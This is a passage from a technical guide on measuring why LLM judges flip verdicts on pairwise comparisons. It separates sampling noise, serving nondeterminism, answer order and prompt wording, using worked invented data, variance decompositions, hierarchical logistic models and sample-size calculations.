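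Reversing the labels on identical answers then distinguishes a preference for a position from a preference for a letter. Half the calls in the main experiment could also use reversed labels, since the effect may change when the answers differ.

Identical answers also provide a check on the data, because swapping them produces exactly the same prompt. Any difference between the two supposed orders must therefore come from noise or a bookkeeping error. Feng and colleagues ran a similar check for wording by assigning different template names to identical prompts. With two repeats per cell, the usual estimate of disagreement due to wording was still 4.1 percentage points. The analysis has to correct for this bias.

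### Controlling the server

If all calls with one template run in the morning and all calls with another in the evening, a change in server load can look like a wording effect. The evaluator prevents this by interleaving the calls, dividing the experiment into blocks and running one call from every cell in each block, in random order. Usami and colleagues spread their main experiment over twelve blocks after a fixed sequence in an earlier study had left drift as a possible explanation. Interleaving also separates repeats of the same cell, which might agree more than they normally would if they ran within seconds of each other under the same server load.

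If a cache returns stored verdicts for identical repeats but not for reworded prompts, all the noise in the reworded calls looks like an effect of wording. Evaluators should disable such caching or, if they can't, choose another provider.

The model version and the rest of the judge's setup have to stay fixed throughout the experiment. Usami and colleagues define a judge as a combination of model, chat format, instructions, generation settings, output parser and serving system, and treat a change in any of them as a new judge. Repeating the same few comparisons in every block can reveal a change the provider didn't announce. Sunkavalli stored every request and response word for word because the service offered no way to set the random seed. With that record, an evaluator can later check whether a flip came from the model's response or from the parser.

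For an open-weight judge, the evaluator can run repeats at the normal temperature and at temperature zero, using both ordinary and batch-invariant serving at each. Disagreement between repeats at temperature zero on the ordinary server is serving noise. Disagreement at the normal temperature on the batch-invariant server is sampling noise, provided each repeat has a new random seed. At temperature zero with batch-invariant serving, repeats shouldn't disagree, however close the answers are.

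vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation lists support for NVIDIA processors with compute capability 8.0 or higher and for certain AMD and Intel hardware. But turning the mode on doesn't guarantee identical outputs. The developer monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes an automated test that compared two ways of generating the same text at temperature zero with the mode on. The outputs should have matched, but on NVIDIA's L4 processors they sometimes didn't. Evaluators should therefore send the same prompts alone and under heavy load, and compare the full outputs before they rely on this control.

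Running a model locally at temperature zero may remove serving noise even without special kernels. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of AI agents for clinical decisions, reports that measured instability fell to zero for three of four local models. It was 0.027 for the fourth and 0.023 for a hosted model. The audit couldn't set the temperature for two other hosted models, a common obstacle with commercial judges. In such cases, repeats still measure the total noise, but the evaluator can't separate sampling noise from serving noise.

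### Choosing the templates

Comparing prompt templates can show the effect of wording only if all the templates call for the same judgment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

Even a small change in how strict the prompt is can alter the judge's task. Usami and colleagues found that a stricter template stopped Qwen2.5 32B from picking winners among answers of equal quality. But the judge also declared more ties on pairs that differed by one requirement, which reduced its success on those pairs from 94% to 50%. The two templates probably set different thresholds for preferring one answer.

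People who don't know the judge's results should check whether the templates are equivalent. They can read two templates side by side and say whether any pair of answers should have a different winner under one than under the other. A stronger test is to have separate groups of people judge the same answers, each group using a different template. If the groups' vote shares differ by more than chance would explain, the templates probably aren't equivalent.

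Another option is to reorder the sentences without changing them. One of the four template families in Feng and colleagues' study used the same five sentences in 12 different orders. Within this family, the estimated effect of the template was larger at lower temperatures for both models they tested, as it was for changes in vocabulary and grammar. Reordering might change the emphasis, but it can't introduce a new criterion. Feng and colleagues leave having people check the templates' meaning to future work.

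Testing one paraphrase gives little evidence about the effect of wording in general, because another paraphrase may have a very different effect. Sunkavalli tested a paraphrased rubric in Portuguese and another in English. The ranking of judges from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed much more in English (0.56).

Zhu proposes a study that treats the phrasings of a judge's instructions as a sample. The judge would score 210 answers under three paraphrases of its instructions, with the answers and checklist unchanged. The analysis would divide the variation in scores into differences between answers, differences between phrasings and a remainder. Repeating a single phrasing can't measure the effect of wording. In a pilot, a judge gave 20 answers the same scores on two runs, for a perfect reliability of 1.000, but another phrasing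 might still change those scores.

Zhu simulated the proposed study, with three phrasings, 200 times but didn't run it on a real judge. In one scenario, the judge had no noise under a given phrasing, and the true variance between phrasings was 0.175. The estimates averaged 0.177, close to the true value, but their standard deviation was 0.183, larger than the variance itself. The reliability coefficient for a single phrasing ranged from 0.667 at the 5th percentile to 0.988 at the 95th. Three phrasings are therefore too few, because the same judge could look mediocre in one study and almost perfect in another.

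Three phrasings are too few to estimate precisely how much verdicts vary with wording, even with more answers, because they provide only two independent differences. If the shifts between phrasings are normally distributed and other noise is small, the standard error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(m − 1)) times the variance, where m is the number of phrasings. That is 100% of the variance for three phrasings, 71% for five, 47% for ten and 21% for 48. The phrasings should also come from several writers, because 48 variations by one person may share that person's habits.

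Adapting Zhu's design to pairwise judging requires repeated calls for every combination. A phrasing may favor X in one pair and Y in the next, and with only one call per combination, these pair-specific effects can't be separated from sampling noise. With repeats, using many pairs makes the pair-specific effects easier to estimate. The number of templates still limits how well we can estimate a tendency that a template produces on all pairs, such as more ties or a stronger preference for the first answer.

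### What would refute each explanation?

An explanation can fail because the proposed cause has no effect or because its effect is too small to account for the flips. An estimate near zero refutes the explanation only if the experiment could have detected the smallest effect that matters. The evaluator has to choose that threshold before running the experiment.

If identical calls almost always agree at the judge's normal temperature, but swapping the answer order or using a new prompt template changes many verdicts, sampling noise can't be the main cause. If identical calls disagree as often at temperature zero as at the normal temperature, the noise comes from something other than token sampling.

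The serving explanation fails if verdicts keep flipping at the same rate at temperature zero on a server that has passed the check for identical outputs under load. The likely causes would then be an unrecorded change of order, a different prompt or a parsing error. The serving explanation also fails for a particular judge if its repeated verdicts at temperature zero never disagree on close pairs, even when the load varies.

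Finding that flips stay as common after planted errors widen the quality gap between two answers would refute the near-tie explanation. The evaluator first has to confirm that the judge can detect the errors, for example by asking in separate calls whether each altered statement is true. Otherwise, the flips could still be due to near-ties, because a judge that misses the errors may rate the answers as almost equal.

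The experiment refutes a position effect only if calls in opposite orders disagree no more often than calls in the same order, including on close pairs and under each template. An equal number of wins for both positions isn't enough, because a preference for the first answer on some pairs can cancel out a preference for the second on others.

The experiment rules out a wording effect for the phrasings tested if templates that passed the equivalence check produce no excess disagreement in either answer order. An excess that appears only between templates that people also interpret differently doesn't change that conclusion.

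## How should such an experiment be analysed, and how many calls does it need?

For each combination of pair, order and template, the crossed experiment records how often the judge picked answer X across the repeats. The analysis uses these counts to work out how much disagreement comes from noise, how much from order and how much from wording.

The invented data set below is small enough to work through by hand. It has one pair of nearly tied answers and one pair in which one answer is clearly better. The judge compares each pair in both orders under each of two templates, with 100 calls per combination, and must pick a winner every time. Each entry shows how many of those 100 calls answer X won.

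| Invented data | Template 1, X first | Template 1, X second | Template 2, X first | Template 2, X second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Clear pair | 99 | 94 | 97 | 94 |

### Splitting the disagreement

Take two calls on the near tie and draw the order and template at random for each. X wins 55% of all calls, so the two calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%. Feng and colleagues prove that this total is the sum of four parts:

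- **Within cells.** The disagreement rates in the four cells are 32%, 48%, 48% and 48%, which average 44%.
- **Order.** X wins 70% of calls when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so each order is 15 points away from the overall 55%. The part due to order is twice the square of that distance, 2 × 0.15², or 4.5%.
- **Template.** X wins 60% under template 1 and 50% under template 2. Each is 5 points from the overall rate, which gives 2 × 0.05², or 0.5%.
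- **Interaction.** If the effects of order and template simply added up, X would win 55 + 15 + 5 = 75% of calls when it comes first under template 1. It wins 80%. All four cells miss their predictions by 5 points, which gives another 0.5%.

The same steps for the clear pair give a total of 7.68%, of which 7.59% is within cells.

### Correcting for chance differences between cells

Two cells with the same choice probability will usually produce slightly different counts. Squaring the difference makes it positive, so chance alone creates an apparent effect of order or wording.

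With R repeats, the share of wins in a cell has a variance of p(1−p)/R. Each effect in the two-by-two design combines four such shares, each weighted by one quarter, so its variance is the average of p(1−p), divided by 4R. Each part is twice a squared effect, so chance adds twice this variance, which equals the within-cell disagreement rate divided by 4R. The correction subtracts this amount from the order, template and interaction parts. The within-cell rate must also be multiplied by R/(R−1) so that it counts only pairs of distinct calls.

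| Part of the disagreement (%) | Near tie, raw | Near tie, corrected | Clear pair, raw | Clear pair, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within cells | 44.00 | 44.44 | 7.59 | 7.67 |
| Order | 4.50 | 4.39 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Template | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.005 | −0.014 |
| Interaction | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.005 | −0.014 |
| Total | 49.50 | 49.61 | 7.68 | 7.70 |

A negative estimate means the cells differ less than they typically would by chance. Feng and colleagues keep such values because replacing them with zero would bias the average over many pairs upward.

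With 100 repeats, the correction hardly matters. With four repeats per cell, chance would add 2.8 percentage points to each of the three parts in the near tie, about seven times the true template part. The correction can therefore change which judge looks more sensitive to wording. Feng and colleagues tested 50 items with six templates and four repeats. The correction lowered the template part from 2.5 points to 0.5 for Qwen3.6, but only from 1.9 to 1.8 for Gemma 3. Qwen had looked more sensitive only because its repeated calls disagreed with each other more. The reversal is clear for these 50 items but may not hold for others, because the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

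Their test with identical prompts under different names shows that the correction works. The false wording effect of 4.1 points became −0.5.

### A logistic model for many pairs

The split describes one pair at a time. To find out what the effects have in common across pairs, we can extend the choice model from earlier sections. Let X be the answer that the independent measure rates higher, with the label assigned at random if the two are equal. Let d be the quality gap, s = +1 when X comes first and −1 when it comes second, and t = +1 for template 1 and −1 for template 2. For pair i, the log-odds that the judge picks X are

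k·d + b·s + c·d·s + m·d·t + h·s·t + uᵢ + vᵢ·s + wᵢ·t.

The first five coefficients are the same for all pairs. The last three vary from pair to pair around an average of zero, and the model estimates how widely they vary. This is called a hierarchical model.

| Coefficient | What it means if it isn't zero |
|---|---|
| k | The judge responds to the quality gap |
| b | The judge favors one position when the answers are equal |
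| c | The advantage of a position changes as the gap widens |
| m | One template makes the judge respond more strongly to quality |
| h | One template strengthens the preference for a position |
| uᵢ | The judge prefers one answer for reasons that the measured gap misses, such as length |
| vᵢ | The position effect differs between pairs, perhaps even in direction |
| wᵢ | Rewording helps X on some pairs and Y on others |

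The analysis includes no average template term because the label X is arbitrary when two answers are equal, so a template can't favor X across all such pairs. If X always came from the same model, an average template term would make sense and would show whether the wording helps that model. With more than two templates, m, h and wᵢ each have a separate value for every template, drawn from a distribution whose width measures how much phrasing matters.

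Sampling noise has no coefficient of its own, because it follows from the log-odds. The closer the log-odds are to zero, the more often repeated calls disagree. A noisier judge has smaller coefficients overall, so comparing b between two judges can be misleading. The ratio b/k is easier to compare because it gives the position effect in units of quality.

At temperature zero, many cells will have 0 or 100 wins, which makes their log-odds infinite. The hierarchical model pulls the estimates for these cells toward those of the other cells, but the results then depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The split of disagreement avoids this problem, so it is the better choice at temperature zero.

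### Why an interaction can disappear

In the invented data, putting X first raises its win rate by 30 points in the near tie (from 40% to 70%) and by 4 points in the clear pair (from 94% to 98%). Measured in percentage points, order and quality interact strongly.

The interaction disappears on the logistic scale. Half the difference in log-odds between the two orders, averaged over templates, is 0.65 for the near tie and 0.64 for the clear pair, so c is about zero. A small shift in log-odds changes the probability by p(1−p) times the shift. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.96, so the same preference for the first position changes the probability much less in the clear pair.

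The interaction between order and template remains on the log-odds scale. In the near tie, order shifts X's win rate by 40 points under template 1 and 20 under template 2, or by 1.79 and 0.81 in log-odds. If one template makes the judge favor the first answer and another makes it favor the second, no change of scale can remove the interaction, because the two order effects have opposite signs.

The right scale depends on the question. An evaluator needs percentages to predict how many verdicts will change, and log-odds to test whether a judge relies more on position when answers are close. The link that Shi and colleagues found between position bias and the quality gap is in percentages, so it could appear even if the position effect is constant in log-odds.

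The clear pair can't settle this by itself. Only 16 of its 400 calls picked Y, so its estimate of 0.64 has a standard error of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the near tie. The true shift could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Two pairs are also too few to show how widely u, v and w vary, which takes dozens.

### Two answers to "which cause drives flips?"

In the near tie, about 90% of the disagreement is within cells and 9% comes from order, so by that count noise causes most of the flips. Within-cell disagreement is 44% in the near tie and 8% in the clear pair, because the judge's preference is weaker when the answers are close.

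But in all four cells, the majority of verdicts favors whichever answer comes first. If the evaluator replaced each single call under template 1 with a majority vote over 100 repeats, X would win nearly every vote when it came first, and Y would win about 98% of votes when X came second. Almost all the remaining disagreement would then come from order, even though the judge and the answers hadn't changed.

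Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, as the earlier example with two templates showed. Feng and colleagues give a formula for two conditions whose log-odds at temperature 1 are +a and −a. Total disagreement is 50%, and the part due to the difference between conditions is ½ tanh²(a/2T) at temperature T. With a = 0.65, roughly the position effect in the near tie, order accounts for 5 of the 50 percentage points at temperature 1, 16 at 0.5 and 49.7 at 0.1.

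The main source of disagreement also differs between real judges. In the same four-judge comparison that reversed the ranking of Qwen and Gemma, noise between identical calls made up 76% of total disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 89% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, answer order made up the largest share. An evaluator should therefore report each source's share of the disagreement, how often the favored answer changes, the temperature, and the number of calls behind each verdict.

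### Correcting the position effect for random flips

Some researchers already separate noise from bias with a simpler model. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, assume that a judge has an underlying verdict on every pair in a given order, and that each call reverses it with probability q. Let a be the share of underlying verdicts that match the human choice. An observed verdict matches if the underlying one does and isn't reversed, or if it doesn't and is. The observed share is therefore

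a(1−q) + (1−a)q = a(1−2q) + q,

and solving for a gives

a = (observed share − q) / (1−2q).

The position bias is the corrected share when the human choice comes first, minus the corrected share when it comes second. Suppose people prefer X in the near tie. Under template 1, the underlying verdict is X when X comes first (with q = 0.2) and Y when X comes second (with q = 0.4). The corrected shares are then 1 and 0, so the bias is 100 points, although the probability of choosing X shifts by only 40 points. This is because the correction estimates how often order changes the favored answer rather than how much it changes the probability.

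However, the paper's procedure estimates q incorrectly, because it uses the rate at which two repeats disagree. In this model, that rate is 2q(1−q), which is nearly twice q when q is small. For the near tie with X first, the rate is 0.32, which would give an impossible corrected share of 1.33. If D is the disagreement rate, the correct value of 1−2q is √(1−2D).

The error matters little for stable judges. Wei and colleagues ran their main experiments at a temperature of 0.1, where GPT-4o's repeated verdicts on summaries disagreed about 3% of the time. If both orders are equally noisy, the measured position bias is about 3% too large. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 8% to 9% disagreement, it is about 10% too large.

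A more serious problem is that the formula assumes q doesn't depend on whether the underlying verdict matches the human one. Wei and colleagues say this assumption needs further investigation. Near ties are noisier, and judges disagree with people more often on them. Suppose that half the pairs are clear, with no noise and full agreement with people, and the other half are near ties with q = 0.4 and 50% agreement. The underlying verdicts match the human ones on 75% of all pairs, but the formula with the average q of 0.2 gives 92%. Estimating q separately for near ties and clear pairs would reduce this error.

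Even with these flaws, the experiment provides good evidence that position and template interact. Wei and colleagues tested three OpenAI models with templates from published papers, eight for summaries and ten for helpful chat responses. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and estimated q from five repeats on 200 of them. On summaries, GPT-4o favored the first position by 0.11 with one template and the second by 0.15 with another. GPT-3.5 Turbo's five most accurate templates ranged from favoring the first position by 0.24 to favoring the second by 0.29. The standard deviations across five samples of 200 pairs were at most 0.04, so neither noise nor the error in q is likely to explain the reversals. The templates differ in criteria as well as phrasing, so the reversals aren't purely an effect of wording.

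### Estimating position from swapped pairs

*BayesJudge* estimates the position effect from verdicts in both orders and allows ties. Each pair has a preference θ and a tendency to tie τ. Each judge j has a position effect βⱼ, which is positive if the judge favors the first answer. When X comes first, the probabilities of X, a tie and Y are proportional to

exp(θ + βⱼ), exp(τ) and exp(−θ − βⱼ).

When X comes second, βⱼ changes sign. Dividing the probability of X by that of Y removes τ, so the log-odds are 2θ + 2βⱼ when X comes first and 2θ − 2βⱼ when it comes second. A quarter of their sum is θ, and a quarter of their difference is βⱼ. With only one order, no amount of data can separate θ from βⱼ. In the notation used so far, 2θ is kd and 2βⱼ is b.

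The paper reports a value of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is very large on this scale. If two answers were equally good and the judge picked a winner, the odds would be about 110 to 1 that it picked the second.

The method assumes that position shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every pair and that nothing else differs between the orders. The first assumption failed for Vardasbi and colleagues' judges, which favored different positions on different pairs. A single βⱼ would average these effects away. The model also has no template term, although in the near tie β would be 0.45 under template 1 and 0.20 under template 2.

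In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the estimates of βⱼ converged to 0.01 for a judge designed to be unbiased and 1.40 for one designed to favor the first position. Ignoring the position effect reduced the average probability that the model assigned to unseen verdicts by a factor of about 1.7, while ignoring the human raters' errors reduced it by 3%. The simulated data followed the model's own assumptions, so these results show that the estimation works but don't show that real judges behave this way. Real judges return verdicts instead of probabilities, so estimating βⱼ requires combining many pairs.

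### Ties as a third outcome

The split of disagreement needs no change to handle ties if we sum over all verdicts. Feng and colleagues also count unreadable outputs as a separate outcome, which prevents a formatting problem from looking like a preference but doesn't make the data useful. They analysed Claude Haiku's JudgeBench results separately because 82% of its outputs were invalid.

The logistic model needs an extra equation for ties. In the *BayesJudge* model, an evaluator can drop the ties and still estimate the position effect correctly, because the tie parameter τ cancels. But if the judge declares a tie whenever its impressions of the two answers are close, dropping the ties biases the estimate. For example, if the answers are equal, the position effect is 0.65, and the judge returns a tie when the noisy difference in log-odds is between −1 and 1, then X wins 41% of calls when it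 comes first and Y wins 16%. Dropping the ties gives log-odds of 0.94, about 45% more than the true effect. Fitting both the *BayesJudge* model and this threshold model, then checking which predicts the tie rates better, is safer than choosing one in advance.

### How many calls for one pair?

Near p = 0.5, the difference between two shares based on n calls each has a standard error of √(0.5/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a shift of size d therefore requires 0.5 × 2.8²/d², or about 3.9/d², calls per condition.

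| Shift in choice probability | Calls per condition |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 44 |
| 20 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many calls. The invented near-tie example has 200 calls per template, which gave it only about a 50% chance of detecting its 10-point template effect.

Interactions take more calls to detect. Detecting a 20-point position effect takes 196 calls in total, but detecting a 20-point difference between the position effects under two templates takes about 785, because all four cells contribute noise.

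An order effect takes more calls to detect in a clear pair than in a near tie. At the rates in the invented data, detection would take about 39 calls per order in the near tie and 373 in the clear pair, although the shift in log-odds is practically the same.

### Pairs, phrasings and repeats

Most evaluators care about a judge's behavior on pairs in general, not on one particular pair. The average shift over N pairs, with R repeats per condition on each, has a variance of

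(τ² + 0.5/R) / N,

where τ is now the standard deviation of the true shift across pairs. More pairs reduce both terms, but more repeats reduce only the second. Suppose the average shift is 5 points and τ is 20 points. For 80% power, the experiment needs:

| Repeats per condition | Pairs | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,696 | 3,392 |
| 2 | 911 | 3,644 |
| 5 | 440 | 4,400 |
| 20 | 205 | 8,200 |
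| 100 | 142 | 28,400 |
| Unlimited | 126 | – |

The experiment needs at least 126 pairs, however many times each one is repeated. One repeat per condition takes the fewest calls, but it can't separate noise from effects that differ between pairs. Two repeats can, and they take only 7% more calls. These figures assume that every pair is a near tie, so a typical benchmark would need somewhat fewer calls.

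Prompt wording works the same way. If every call uses template 1, more calls will estimate X's 60% win rate in the near tie more precisely, but they won't reveal that the rate is 50% under template 2. Sunkavalli found the same problem with judges that were precise but too strict or too lenient, and writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* distinguishes the error from items, prompt variants and repeats, which averaging over each of them reduces, from the effect of the chosen model, temperature or scoring method, which stays the same however much data the evaluator collects with that choice.

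The choice of judge is one of these fixed effects. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows that when the same judges evaluate every answer, their average bias is identical in every cell, so averaging over questions and answers does not remove it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that collecting more items can overcome the error from sampling items but not from the judge.

An average shift also misses effects that cancel between pairs. The squared effects from the split don't cancel, and repeats are more useful for measuring them. Feng and colleagues prove that, with R repeats, N pairs and K templates, the smallest template effect a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/(R√(NK)). Doubling the repeats halves it, while doubling the pairs reduces it by only 29%. With 40 pairs, 48 templates, both orders and four repeats (15,360 calls), their test is guaranteed to detect a template effect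 of 2.3 percentage points with 95% probability. With 152 pairs, six templates and 16 repeats (29,184 calls), that falls to 0.7 points. The guarantee applies only to the pairs and templates in the experiment, so an evaluator who wants to generalize still needs more of them.

A reasonable compromise is to judge 205 pairs in both orders under ten templates, with two repeats of each combination, which also takes 8,200 calls. Each pair gets 20 calls per order, so the experiment can detect an average position effect of 5 points under the assumptions above, provided the effect doesn't vary much between templates. Running it at both the normal temperature and zero doubles the total to 16,400 calls, or about 33 million tokens at 2,000 per call.

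### Calls and judges that aren't independent

All these calculations assume independent calls. If repeats share something that affects the verdict, such as the load on the server, they provide less information than the same number of independent calls. When the verdicts of n calls have an average correlation of ρ, the calls are equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 repeats in one session are equivalent to about 17 independent calls. If the evaluator spreads them evenly over ten sessions and only calls in the same session are correlated, they are equivalent to about 69.

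Dependence between repeats also makes the order and template parts of the split look larger, because repeats that run together agree too often. Interleaving the calls avoids most of this problem, and the evaluator can check for any that remains by testing whether repeats from neighboring blocks agree more often than repeats from distant ones. To measure the uncertainty of the final estimates, the evaluator should resample whole pairs with all their calls, because calls on the same pair share its quality gap and its peculiarities.

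The same formula applies to judges. Twenty judges with an average correlation of 0.05 give about as much information as ten independent ones, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. The factors of 1.4 to 1.6 in JudgeSense correspond to correlations of about 0.05 to 0.08 among 20 judges. An evaluator can add a term for each judge's company to the hierarchical model, but three or four companies are too few to estimate it well, so it is better to report each judge separately than to generalize to LLM judges as a group.
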